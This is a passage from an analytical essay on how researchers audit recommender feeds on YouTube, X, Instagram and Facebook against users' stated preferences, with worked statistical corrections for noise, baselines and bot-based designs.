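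The comparison of variety contains a trap that other audits could easily fall into. The largest category took 37% of recommendations but 69% of clicks, which suggests that the app offers a varied selection and its readers narrow it. But a handful of clicks looks narrow by chance. Suppose a long list is split evenly among five categories. Its concentration on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (the sum of squared shares) is 0.2. A reader who clicks two articles at random has one chance in five of landing in the same category twice, for an index of 1, and otherwise scores 0.5, so her expected concentration is

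$$0.2\times 1 + 0.8\times 0.5 = 0.6,$$

three times that of the list, without any preference at all.

Park corrected for this by repeatedly sampling each person's recommendations down to the number of articles that person had clicked. Before the correction, the average gap in entropy, a measure of how evenly the categories are spread, was 0.29. Afterward, it was 0.03 among people with at least five clicks and about 0.01 among those with ten. On the index, however, clicks in the group with the fullest records were still more concentrated than the matched recommendations, by 0.08 (interval 0.06 to 0.10). Some narrowing seems to be real, but much less than it appears in the raw logs.

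Park acknowledges several limits to the audit. The log records which articles were on a list, but not whether anyone saw them. It doesn't record the order of events within a day, so a click may have come before the recommendation. The app stores only the current version of each profile, so nobody can tell whether people clicked what they had already selected or later changed their selections to fit their clicks. A click shows that someone opened an article, not that they read it, and an article's category doesn't indicate its viewpoint. The audit covers one app and estimates no causal effects.

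None of the three records measures informed preference either, and the categories are too coarse to substitute for it. Joan might select politics, get a list full of politicians shouting at each other, and open every item. All three records would match perfectly, even though she wanted explanations instead.

### Every baseline has a history

Most audits of social networks use a chronological feed as the baseline, but it isn't neutral. A friend who posts ten times a day takes up 35 times as many places as a friend who posts twice a week, regardless of which one Joan would rather hear from. Stray and colleagues add that a chronological feed has no defence against spam and can contain more borderline material than a ranked one.

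In an audit with 463 volunteers, Bouchaud and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking raised visibility by 162%, with a wide margin of error, for accounts that had averaged fewer than 1.4 tweets a week, and lowered it by 22% for accounts averaging more than ten a day. This is a distortion relative to what the accounts published, but many listeners would probably ask for it.

The chronological feed also depends on whom people follow, which the ranked feed can influence, as the experiment on switching X's algorithm on and off found. Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich simulate how this affects an amplification ratio in *The Myth of the Algorithm* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). In the simulation, a hundred accounts have interests drawn from the same distribution. The system shows each account the posts closest to its interests, but gives a few favoured accounts an arbitrary boost. People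 follow some of the accounts they see. After fifty rounds, the researchers divide how often the favoured accounts appear in the ranked feed by how often they appear in the chronological one.

If the system had been fair for those fifty rounds and then introduced a large boost, the ratio would be about four, correctly revealing the favouritism. With a constant boost throughout, the ratio shows no amplification, however large the boost, because the follow lists already reflect it. If the system reduces a long-standing boost to a small one, the ratio falls below one, and the accounts it still favours appear disadvantaged. The simulation is deliberately crude (people follow accounts at random from those they see), but the mechanism doesn't depend on that. If an auditor finds no difference between a ranked and a chronological feed, the ranking may be fair, or it may have been unfair for years.

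Some services lack even a flawed baseline of this kind, since a chronological list of everything new on Spotify or YouTube would be useless. Bouchaud and colleagues had the same problem with part of the Twitter feed. About 37% of the tweets on their volunteers' timelines came from accounts the volunteers didn't follow, and the researchers left those tweets out of the ratio because they had no baseline to divide by. Stray and colleagues mention a textbook recommender or an earlier version of the platform's own recommender as substitutes, but think neither is a natural choice.

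The problem is less serious when the question specifies the alternative. If a legislature is deciding whether to require a chronological option, the chronological feed is the right comparison, even with biased follow lists, because that is what people would get. The general question of whether a feed serves listeners well doesn't specify an alternative, so anyone asking it should report several baselines. Lum and Lazovich suggest using no baseline in some cases. They would count how many people see plainly harmful material. To assess fairness among speakers, they would track how unequal exposure is, alongside how satisfied readers are.

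Measuring regret doesn't require choosing a baseline, but it does require knowing the best feed that the supply of posts allows. Nobody observes that feed, because there are too many candidate posts to ask about. Milli and colleagues built a feed from Twitter users' own statements by re-ranking about twenty posts per person, the top ten from the ranked feed and the top ten from the chronological one. They caution that the platform has a much larger pool. Joan's equivalent pool is B, C, D and E, since neither feed shows A. The best pair in it is worth 6, so her measured regret is 6 instead of 9. If the values are accurate, a small pool can only make regret look too low. Adding a random sample of posts that neither feed showed would bring the estimate closer to the true regret, but the pool would still lack the posts that speakers never wrote because the ranking gave them no reason to.

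### Asking twice

The values are not accurate because they come from people answering questions. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) studied the noise in users' ratings in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, and *Rate it again* (2009) describes this noise as large enough to affect the accuracy of recommendations. A person may give the same film four stars in March and three in April without having changed her mind about it.

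Noise of this kind makes a feed look further from its listeners than it is. Write an answer as $y = v + e$, where $v$ is what the post is worth to the person and $e$ is an error unrelated to $v$ or to the feed's score $s$. The errors add variance to the answers without adding any agreement with the scores, so

$$\operatorname{corr}(s,y) = \operatorname{corr}(s,v)\,\sqrt{\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(v)}{\operatorname{Var}(v)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}.$$

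Here $\rho$ is the *reliability* of the answers, the share of their variance that reflects real differences in value. An auditor can estimate it by asking the same people the same questions again, because if the two sets of errors are independent, the correlation between the two sets of answers is $\rho$. Dividing the measured correlation by $\sqrt\rho$ then removes the effect of the noise. (This is exact for ordinary correlation and only approximate for ranks.)

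Suppose a feed's scores correlate at 0.40 with people's answers, and those answers correlate at 0.64 with the ones the same people give a week later. Dividing 0.40 by the square root of 0.64, which is 0.80, corrects for noise in the answers and gives 0.50. Before correction, even a recommender that ranked every post by its true value would have scored only 0.80. Researchers call this limit that noise sets on measured accuracy the magic barrier.

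Unreliable answers are a larger danger when an auditor compares topics. Suppose a recommender fits Joan's preferences for family photographs and for news equally well, with a true correlation of 0.8 for both. Her answers about photographs are consistent, with a reliability of 0.81, but her answers about news waver, and their reliability is only 0.36. The auditor measures correlations of 0.72 for photographs and 0.48 for news, and might well report that the news feed has diverged from what she wants. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the reliability, 0.9 for photographs and 0.6 for news, gives 0.8 for both.

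Noise in the answers distorts regret in a different way, by inflating it. Suppose all five posts were worth exactly 0 to Joan and she answered +1 or −1 to each at random. The pair on her screen would score 0 on average, but the auditor compares it with the pair that scored best, and five random answers usually include at least two +1s. That best pair scores about 1.56 on average, so the auditor reports that much regret when there is none. A second round of answers fixes this too. The auditor picks the best pair using the first round and scores it using the second, so the luck that got the pair picked doesn't affect its score, and the regret averages zero. When the posts really do differ, this method errs slightly low, because noise in the first round sometimes leads the auditor to the wrong pair. Using one round for both steps errs high, so on average the true figure lies between the two.

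The baseline difference doesn't need this correction, because errors that average zero cancel out across many posts and people. They make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, which is a good reason to prefer the baseline difference when a survey can ask only once. Differences expressed in standard deviations are an exception, because the noise inflates the standard deviation and shrinks the result.

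The correction assumes that the errors in the two rounds are independent and that the person's view hasn't changed between them. If Joan remembers her earlier answer and repeats it, the reliability estimate is too high and the correction is too small. If she really changes her mind during the week, the correction is too large. In a small sample, a corrected correlation can exceed 1. The correction also doesn't remove a bias that affects both answers equally, such as wanting to seem like a person who reads long explanations.

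Behaviour is noisy as well, and a platform can check it by the same method without surveying anyone. Deezer's *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) treats a play as a positive signal and a skip, usually within the first 30 seconds, as a negative one, and uses the fact that people replay songs. The signal is more reliable for a song that someone finishes nine times out of ten than for one she finishes half the time. But consistency shows only that the signal isn't an accident. If Joan opens videos of shouting politicians every night for a month, her clicks are very reliable data, but she may still wish she had watched something else.

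## Audits from outside the platform

Researchers have to know which posts appeared in people's feeds before they can ask those people how much they valued the posts. Platforms keep that record but seldom share it, so outsiders have to capture feeds as they appear.

In *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues borrowed the idea of an audit from research on discrimination, where investigators might send landlords matching letters from applicants with different names. Course slides from Penn HCI list the paper's five types of audit. In a *code audit*, researchers read the software, as Bekavac and Mayer did with X's. In a *noninvasive user audit*, they ask people what they saw or did, so the results depend on memory. In a *scraping audit*, they send a site many requests and save the responses. In a *sock-puppet audit*, they use a program to operate accounts as a person would,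 and in a *crowdsourced audit*, they recruit real people as testers.

Studies of recommenders mostly use either programmed accounts or volunteers. The table divides these into five designs.

| Design | What it can identify | Main costs | What would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted accounts | How recommendations respond to behaviour the researcher chose | Creating accounts and keeping the platform from blocking them | Behaviour unlike any real person's |
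| Paired accounts | The effect of one difference between otherwise identical accounts | More accounts, and real histories to copy | Chance differences between identical accounts |
| Donated data | What real people watched over months or years | Recruiting volunteers and protecting their privacy | Missing records of what people declined |
| Recording extension | What real people's feeds contained | The same, plus repairs whenever the site changes | Posts that loaded but nobody looked at, and use on phones |
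| Reranking extension | The effect of order on what people do | The same, plus consent to an altered feed | Later recommendations that react to the altered clicks |

In a scripted audit, a researcher opens a new account, has a program watch fifty videos on a subject, and saves the recommendations that follow. In a paired-account audit, two programs use separate accounts and behave identically up to a chosen moment, then differ in one respect. Even accounts that behave identically get somewhat different recommendations, so the researcher needs several of each kind to check that recommendations differ more between the two groups than within them.

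People can donate data by downloading their own history from a platform, removing anything they want to keep private, and giving the rest to researchers. This history can include viewing on phones, which browser extensions usually miss. Some views that came from recommendations would probably have happened without them. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who visits Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat, but might have searched for a hat anyway. Attributing all such clicks to the recommender gives an estimate of roughly 10–30% of a site's activity, which is probably too high.

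A recording extension saves the page as the volunteer's browser displays it, including the posts the volunteer ignores. A reranking extension also randomly changes the order of the posts before the page appears, so auditors can separate the effect of a post's position from the effect of its appeal, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues did in their search experiment.

Reranking a feed is harder than reranking a search because the platform uses the listener's behavior to choose later posts. If the extension moves political clips down on Monday and the listener opens fewer of them, the platform may send fewer on Tuesday, when the extension leaves the order unchanged. Tuesday's feed is then no longer a reliable example of a feed that was never reranked. Keeping each person in one condition for the whole study avoids this but requires more participants. An extension that only reorders the posts it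 receives also can't measure the effect of choosing different candidate posts.

### Accounts that click on everything

Many scripted audits have a program click on whatever the site recommends. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) reports that such audits of YouTube found that blindly following recommendations led to ideologically biased ones. These audits show what the system recommends to an account that accepts every recommendation, but real people skip most of what they see.

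Suppose a fifth of the recommended videos are extreme. An account that picks at random will watch 20% extreme videos. A viewer who passes over nine in ten of the extreme ones, and is otherwise no choosier than the program, will watch

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.1}{0.2\times 0.1+0.8} = 2.4\%.$$

The difference then grows because the recommender treats each view as a sign of interest. The program's accidental clicks lead the recommender to suggest more extreme videos, and the program clicks on those too.

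Researchers also have to choose which videos the account watches before they start recording its recommendations. An account that watches only far-right videos may not resemble any real viewer. In the viewing data that Hosseinmardi and colleagues used, only about 1% of histories were mostly far-right news, while roughly 66% were almost entirely centrist. A result for the 1% can be important, but applying it to YouTube's whole audience would greatly exaggerate the problem.

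Even an audit that uses a realistic account needs a comparison with what the person would have watched without recommendations. Someone who watches ten recommended conspiracy videos might have searched for twelve if none had been recommended. A program that clicks at random can also understate what some people encounter, since a viewer who looks for shouting matches will find more of them than the program does.

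### Bots that first copy a person

Hosseinmardi and colleagues dealt with these problems by giving their bots real viewing histories. They used the desktop browsing of 87,988 people in a representative American panel run by the ratings company Nielsen, recorded from October 2021 to December 2022. From people who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos, they drew sequences of 120 consecutive videos. They chose 125 of these sequences. Thirty-two were centrist, and the other 93 came from the far-right group and contained low, medium or high amounts of far-right content.

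For each sequence, four logged-in bots watched the person's first 60 videos. They stayed on each video for half as long as the person had, up to ten minutes. At that point YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot, the control, went on to watch the next 60 videos that the person had actually watched. The other three ignored the person's choices and followed a rule:

- one always played the top video in the sidebar, which YouTube labels "up next";
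- one picked at random from the first 30 videos in the sidebar;
- one picked at random from the first 15 on the home page.

The researchers repeated this an average of 2.6 times per sequence to allow for chance. They gave each video its channel's partisanship score, on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.08. Higher scores are further right. They subtracted the score of each rule-following bot's videos from the control's and called the result the user's preference:

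$$\hat y^{\text{pref}} = y^{\text{control}} - y^{\text{rule}}.$$

If the person's own next videos score 0.20 on average and the up-next bot's videos score 0.12, the difference is 0.08. A positive difference means that relying on the recommender led to less partisan viewing than the person's actual choices did.

That was the usual result. The four bots differed little for centrists, with effect sizes below 0.2. The gap widened as the person's history became more partisan, and it was large for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. With up-next, each additional far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by about 0.003, so twenty more widened it by 0.06, or three-quarters of a standard deviation. The recommended videos didn't become noticeably more or less extreme as the bots went deeper. The researchers got similar results for far-left viewers. The results were also similar when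 the bots of the heaviest far-right viewers subscribed to their three most-watched channels.

The direct comparison between bots is better evidence that recommendations moderate viewing than the regression constants, which the paper also cites as confirmation. The constants are positive for all three rules (0.029 for up-next, 0.016 for the sidebar and 0.047 for the home page), but each is the predicted gap for someone whose first 60 videos included no centrist, right-wing or far-right ones, and hardly anyone in the experiment had such a history.

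Earlier work had found that people who watch several far-right videos in quick succession go on to watch more of them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues looked at people who had watched two to four such videos among their last six. The gap between the control and the rule-following bots generally grew with the number of far-right videos watched. The researchers conclude that these bursts of viewing reflected a change in what the person wanted, because YouTube wasn't recommending the extra videos.

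A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a user's viewing changes. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Within about 30 more videos, their sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from a centrist's. The home page also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared after 90. When the far-right history was 120 videos long, the sidebar changed just as quickly and the home page more slowly.

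Across both experiments, the bots used more than 150 Google accounts to watch 201,915 videos, which took an estimated year and a half or so of viewing time. Even with shortened viewing, studying one part of one site took a lot of work.

### How far the YouTube result goes

The study is strong evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommender was pulling most viewers towards the far right in early 2023, when the bots ran. It is weaker evidence about preference, because the person had found some of the control's videos through recommendations. The experiment therefore compares relying entirely on recommendations with using them in the ordinary way, rather than with having no recommender.

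A recommender can also look moderating because it personalises badly. If it ignored the person's history and recommended average videos with a score of 0, the gap for the viewer whose own videos score 0.20 would be 0.20 instead of 0.08. The worse recommender would then seem to moderate more. Bots also can't show whether six months of recommendations would have changed the person's taste, because bots have no tastes of their own, and these bots went through months of viewing in two or three days.

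The study can't settle whether earlier claims that YouTube radicalised its viewers were true of the older system, because YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 and said the change had cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. It also can't show what YouTube recommends now. The method would need changes for TikTok, where the app plays one clip after another and viewers choose mainly how long to stay. A bot could open the clips from a person's history through links, but a clip opened that way might affect TikTok's later recommendations less than one the app had selected.

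### Adding a listener's judgement

A bot that copies Joan's history also copies the nights she watched politicians shouting at each other when she would have preferred the concert. Researchers can count the shouting clips that YouTube then recommends to the bot. But a scripted account has no preference about what it would watch with full information, so the audit can't measure whether the recommendations diverge from one.

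The same exposure can be good for one listener and bad for another. Suppose a recommender moves a bot from a partisan channel to calmer news. That change would be an improvement for a viewer who watches partisan commentary out of habit and regrets it, but a viewer who has thought about it and values that commentary would consider it a loss. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' measure gives both the same score. Exposure alone is enough to judge a recommendation only when hardly any informed listener would want the item, as with a scam.

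An audit of divergence therefore needs real people to judge individual posts. A general question about satisfaction isn't enough, because someone can be content with a feed while regretting a third of it, and their answer wouldn't identify which third. A recording extension can supply the posts. The researcher draws some from the person's feed and some from a baseline feed, hides each post's source and number of likes, and asks the person to view each one and say how worthwhile it was. Repeating some of the questions a week later measures how reliable the answers are.

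This is affordable for a fairly small team. Suppose 500 people each rate ten posts from each of two feeds. If one person's ratings vary with a standard deviation of 1, and the true difference between the feeds varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the average difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1/10+1/10+0.3^2}{500}} = 0.024.$$

With 10,000 judgements, the 95% interval is about 0.05 either side of the estimate, which is precise enough to detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. A bot can collect 10,000 recommendations without surveying anyone, which helps explain why exposure audits are so common. Researchers have audited X with real users' judgements, but most of the designs in the table measure only exposure or clicks unless someone adds a survey.

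### The buttons on YouTube

A listener who presses "Not interested" states a preference about one item, and an auditor can check what the platform does with it. Ricks and McCrosky did this for the Mozilla Foundation in *Does This Button Work?* (2022), with 22,722 volunteers who had installed RegretsReporter, a browser extension that recorded their YouTube recommendations from December 2021 to June 2022. According to WIRED, as quoted in infoDOCKET's *YouTube’s ‘Dislike’ Button Doesn’t Do What You Think* (2022), the researchers analysed more than half a billion recommendations made after volunteers used the feedback tools. Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 participants about how much control they felt they had.

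YouTube's "Dislike" button prevented 12% of unwanted recommendations and "Not interested" prevented 11%, according to Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*. Screen Rant reported that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%.

YouTube objected that the researchers had misunderstood the tools. TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want* reports the company's reply that the buttons are meant to stop a particular video or channel, not a whole topic. This is a reasonable point about the 43%. Suppose Joan rejects a video from a channel that would have supplied 43 of the next 100 similar videos. A button that completely blocked that channel and nothing else would score 43%, even though it worked as labeled.

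The objection is less convincing for "Not interested", because the label is ambiguous and a listener who presses it may well mean the whole subject. Mozilla's figures are good evidence that YouTube's buttons did little to remove similar videos at the time, and that someone who wanted the subject gone needed a different control. To show that a button is broken, an audit would also have to count repeat appearances of the same video or channel, which YouTube said the button prevents.

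### Meta's topic controls

Platforms have since begun to offer controls over topics. Instagram introduced Your Algorithm in December 2025, at first for its Reels video feed in the United States. The control shows the topics that Instagram has inferred a person likes from their viewing history, and lets them type in others to see more or less of, according to Vanguard's *Instagram users given new algorithm controls* (2025). Instagram later extended it to the Explore page and said that a change made in either place would apply to both, according to Social Media Today's *Instagram expands Your Algorithm tool to Explore*. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*, reported that it reached the main feed in June 2026.

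The control lets users choose subjects but not accounts. Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, points out that it doesn't help people who want more posts from the accounts they follow. Joan can ask for more live music, but Instagram still decides which accounts it comes from.

Facebook's controls, announced in October 2026, accept instructions in ordinary language. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) says that people can add topics, press "Interested" or "Not interested" on a post, and explain in their own words what they liked or disliked. A large language model interprets the text, and the ranking system combines it with everything else Facebook has inferred about the person. Meta says that recommendations adjust within the same session.

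That claim is about speed, and the announcement doesn't specify how long the effect lasts. The effect often seems to be temporary. When Facebook introduced its "Show more" and "Show less" buttons, Meta wrote in *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) that each would change a post's ranking score "temporarily". Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, reports from Meta's engineering blog that a newly added interest gets extra weight for a limited period. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* reports that a request beginning "Dear Algo" lasts three days on Threads, Meta's text-based network.

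Someone who wants to avoid spoilers until the weekend and someone who wants a subject gone may type nearly the same words, but a short effect suits only the first. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, argues that showing a topic less often, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice are different requests, and that a platform should make clear which one it has accepted. He also asks what happens when an instruction conflicts with later behaviour. Meta has known about such conflicts for years. When it introduced the "Show more" and "Show less" buttons, it mentioned people who like a post and then ask to see less of the same.

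Some of Meta's own figures are encouraging but hard to interpret. In *An Update on the Content We Recommend on Instagram in India* (2026), the company says that people in India report recommended content about half as often as they did a year earlier. It credits changes to its automatic detection of unwanted content, though it also says that it uses "Not interested" feedback to decide what to leave out. Reports may have fallen because unwanted posts became rarer, or because people stopped bothering to report them. The report rate also doesn't measure how often people see posts that they dislike but wouldn't report.

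Social Media Today's article on Explore claims, without giving figures, that most people never use controls of this kind. If that is right, even a control that works perfectly would leave most feeds unchanged. An audit should therefore report how many people use a control as well as what it does for them.

### Does an instruction outlast behaviour?

Suppose Joan tells Facebook that she wants fewer political arguments, and two weeks later she is watching them again. The instruction may have expired, her viewing may have overridden it, or she may have been getting even more of them without it. An auditor can distinguish these possibilities by comparing four matched accounts, but not by looking at her feed alone.

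All four accounts begin by copying the same real person's history. On day 1, two of them enter the instruction. From day 3, one instructed and one uninstructed account watch two political clips to the end every day. Both open the same clips through links, so they watch equal amounts even if their feeds offer different amounts. The other two open no such links. All four scroll through their feeds at the same steady pace and treat every post alike. The researcher records what share of recommended posts are political, using labellers who don't know which account a post came from.

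Some invented results show how to read the test.

| Account | Day 2 | Day 14 | Day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction, no extra viewing | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Instruction, no extra viewing | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| No instruction, extra viewing | 20% | 30% | 35% |
| Instruction, extra viewing | 5% | 20% | 34% |

Without the extra viewing, the instruction removes 15 percentage points throughout, so it hasn't expired. With the extra viewing, it removes 15 points on day 2, 10 on day 14 and 1 on day 28. Write $s_{ab}$ for the political share, where $a$ is 1 if the account gave the instruction and $b$ is 1 if it watched the extra clips. The fraction of the instruction's effect that survives is

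$$K = \frac{s_{01}-s_{11}}{s_{00}-s_{10}},$$

which falls from 1 to 0.67 and then to 0.07. By day 28, behaviour has almost completely overridden the instruction. If the second row had instead climbed back to 20%, the instruction would have expired by itself, and $K$ would have no meaning because its denominator would be zero.

On day 14, the share of political posts in the fourth account's feed is back at 20%. The third account shows that it would have been 30% without the instruction, so the instruction is still removing a third of the political posts. A tester who followed only the fourth account would wrongly conclude that the instruction had stopped working, because an account with no instruction also started at 20%.

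One set of four accounts would give results that are too noisy. With 40 sets, 100 recommended posts per account per day and shares near 20%, random variation in which posts appear would give a difference between shares a 95% interval of about ±2 percentage points. The real interval would be wider because similar posts tend to appear together. A few more accounts that each open a single political clip once would show whether one lapse weakens the instruction. The standard for passing depends on what the platform promised. A "show less" control passes if the difference persists, while an "exclude for 30 days" control fails if political posts appear more often than the labellers' error rate can explain.

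Facebook may block automated accounts or treat them differently, so the researcher should repeat the test with people. Volunteers who already want less of some topic could install an extension that records their feeds, then be randomly assigned to enter the instruction either immediately or four weeks later. They would sometimes lapse and engage with the topic anyway, which would provide the behaviour that contradicts the instruction. They could also judge the replacement posts, which matters if Facebook replaces political arguments with celebrity ones.

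The researcher should ask the volunteers each week whether they still want less of the topic, because only they can say whether a lapse was a change of mind. If Joan says yes while the clips return, the feed is following her clicks against her stated wishes. If she says she has come to enjoy politics, a feed that still followed her old instruction would be diverging from her interests.

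## Two audits of X against users' own statements

Two groups of researchers have compared what X showed users with those users' own statements. In 2023, when X was still Twitter, Milli and colleagues asked users about individual posts. In 2024, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked users about their values for a study published in 2026 as *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. Both studies come closer to measuring divergence than a count of what people saw, although each uses a stand-in for informed preference.

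### Asking about each post

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A Chrome extension copied the first ten posts in each person's ranked timeline and covered the page while it worked, so that nobody saw the posts early. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest posts from the accounts the person followed. They left out advertisements. On average, 2.35 of the ten posts were in both timelines.

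Participants then answered questions about all the posts, which appeared in random order. They said how angry, anxious, happy or sad each author seemed, and how the post made them feel. If a post was political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and whether it changed their feelings about the left and the right. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see posts like this one on Twitter. The researchers scored "Yes" as 1, "Indifferent" as 0 and "No" as −1.

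People could take part up to four times, and the final data contained 1,730 completed surveys. The researchers averaged each person's answers for each timeline, subtracted the chronological average from the ranked one, and averaged the differences across people. They had published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, so they couldn't pick the most striking results. The table gives the differences in units of standard deviations, and a positive number means the average was higher for the ranked timeline.

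| Outcome | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Wanting to see posts like it | 0.06 | −0.18 |

All six differences are statistically significant. Posts hostile to the other political side made up 11.6% of the ranked timeline and 8.5% of the chronological one. After reading the ranked posts, people felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents.

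Milli and colleagues expected the ranked posts to leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankers partly by whether people come back. Readers did report more happiness, but they also reported more of the other three emotions, including anger.

People preferred the ranked timeline's posts only slightly overall, and they preferred the political posts in the chronological timeline. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline, which suggests that time spent is not a good guide to what they want. The ranker was probably better at choosing posts on other subjects. A different mix of subjects wouldn't explain its overall advantage, because people rated the chronological timeline's political posts about as highly as its posts in general.

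The difference for political posts is modest. It is 0.065 on the scale from −1 to 1, about the same as if one post in fifteen had gone from "Yes" to "Indifferent". The average answer for the ranked political posts was still 0.47, so people said "Yes" to them far more often than "No". Anger is a plausible reason for the lower ratings, but the comparison doesn't show that it led people to reject particular posts.

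### A timeline built from the answers

The researchers also simulated a third timeline from each person's roughly twenty posts. It contained the ten that the person most wanted to see, with ties broken at random. The analysis was exploratory, with no hypotheses published in advance.

The people who wrote these posts seemed happier and less angry, sad and anxious than those in the engagement-ranked timeline. The posts were also less partisan and less often hostile. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. If Joan leans left, a timeline like this would show her fewer insults aimed at the left but about as many aimed at the right. The simulated and engagement-ranked timelines did not differ significantly in their effect on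 how people felt about either side.

These results support Miller's assumption that people left to choose will mostly choose agreeable speech. They are stronger evidence than the Maryland study, which weakly suggested the opposite, because the Twitter users were answering for themselves. In a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues contrast this with their own results and suggest that favouring one's political side may be partly a deliberate preference, not just an impulse that engagement data exaggerate. If so, informed preference might favour agreeable politics too.

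The simulation also suggests a way to reduce this drawback. With an average answer of about 0.5, at least half of all posts must have received a "Yes". Many people therefore wanted about enough posts to fill the timeline, or more, so the tie-breaking rule often decided which ones they saw. When the researchers broke ties against hostile posts, hostility fell sharply and people saw no more content from their own side than in the other two timelines. A feed could therefore respect stated preferences while using another standard to choose among posts that people wanted equally. This may work less well with finer ratings, which would produce fewer ties. It might work better with the platform's full supply of posts, which probably includes more civil posts from opponents than a pool half chosen by an engagement ranker.

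### Asking about values

Epstein and colleagues recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported how important they considered each of the 19 values in Shalom Schwartz's widely used psychological theory. A browser extension copied their For You feed and their Following feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow.

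The researchers used a language model, trained further on human ratings, to label the values each post expressed. They estimated which values made X more likely to promote a followed account's post into For You. The 19 values fall into four groups. In the table, a positive coefficient means X was more likely to promote posts expressing those values.

| Group | Examples | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
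| Conservation | Tradition, obeying rules, a safe society | 0.133 |
| Openness to change | Independent thought, novelty, pleasure | 0.034 |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power, wealth | −0.036 |
| Self-transcendence | Caring, equality, tolerance, protecting nature | −0.054 |

"Conservation" here means keeping things stable and safe. It overlaps with political conservatism but isn't the same thing.

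To compare this pattern with what people care about, the researchers calculated a rank correlation for each person between the importance of the values to that person and their amplification by X. A simplified version with only the four groups shows how this works. Suppose Joan ranks self-transcendence first, followed by openness, conservation and self-enhancement. X's order, from the table, is conservation, openness, self-enhancement, self-transcendence. The differences in rank are 3, 0, 2 and 1, so Spearman's formula gives

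$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6(9+0+4+1)}{4(4^2-1)} = -0.4.$$

Her neighbour Tom ranks conservation first, then self-transcendence, openness and self-enhancement. His correlation with the same coefficients is +0.4.

In the actual data, people's values matched those expressed by the accounts they followed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The average correlation between people's values and what X amplified was −0.15 (95% interval −0.17 to −0.13). So among posts from followed accounts, X tended to promote those that fitted people's values less well.

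The average correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a second, preregistered study, it was again clearly negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04). There is therefore good evidence of a mismatch for Democrats, but only weak evidence for Republicans. As the example of Joan and Tom shows, a difference like this can arise even if X treats the two parties the same way. A ranker that tilts equally towards conservation values for everyone will better suit people who hold those values than people who don't.

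Participants seemed not to notice most of the mismatch. When the researchers asked which values X amplified, participants' answers correlated positively with their own values (0.03 for Democrats and 0.16 for Republicans). People who think their feed roughly fits them have little reason to look for another.

A feed can still fit someone's values when the correlation for amplification is negative. Suppose 30% of the posts from accounts Joan follows express caring and 10% express obedience to rules. If X promotes 45% of the caring posts and 55% of the obedience posts, her feed will still have more than twice as many posts about caring. The ranking has moved the feed away from her values, but it hasn't reversed the effect of her choices about whom to follow. The study measured amplification only among posts from followed accounts, so it doesn't show how well For You posts from other accounts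 fit people's values.

### The explanation from replies

Epstein and colleagues suggest that X learned this pattern from replies. Their extension copied people's feeds and recorded what those people did over the next 24 hours. The researchers estimated how well the values in the posts people reacted to matched people's own values.

| Reaction | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
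| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly liked and reposted what fitted their values, but their replies didn't follow this pattern. A Democrat might like a friend's post about a charity and then argue with a politician she dislikes. If X treats her reply to the politician as strong evidence of interest, it will show her more posts like the politician's, and she will argue with some of those too.

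Replies made up 6.8% of the recorded reactions, but they could still have a large influence on X's ranking. In the code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count for up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. At that weight, the 68 replies in every 1,000 reactions would count as much as 1,836 likes, almost twice as much as the other 932 reactions if each counted as one like. This estimate is rough because the weights apply to predicted reactions, not recorded ones, and the ratio may have changed by the autumn of 2024. In the weights X published in August 2026, it is 10 for an ordinary reply.

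The researchers observed which values X amplified and which posts people replied to. They inferred that the replies caused the amplification, and that the extra posts then led to more replies. They say their findings are consistent with this explanation but that it still needs to be tested in an experiment.

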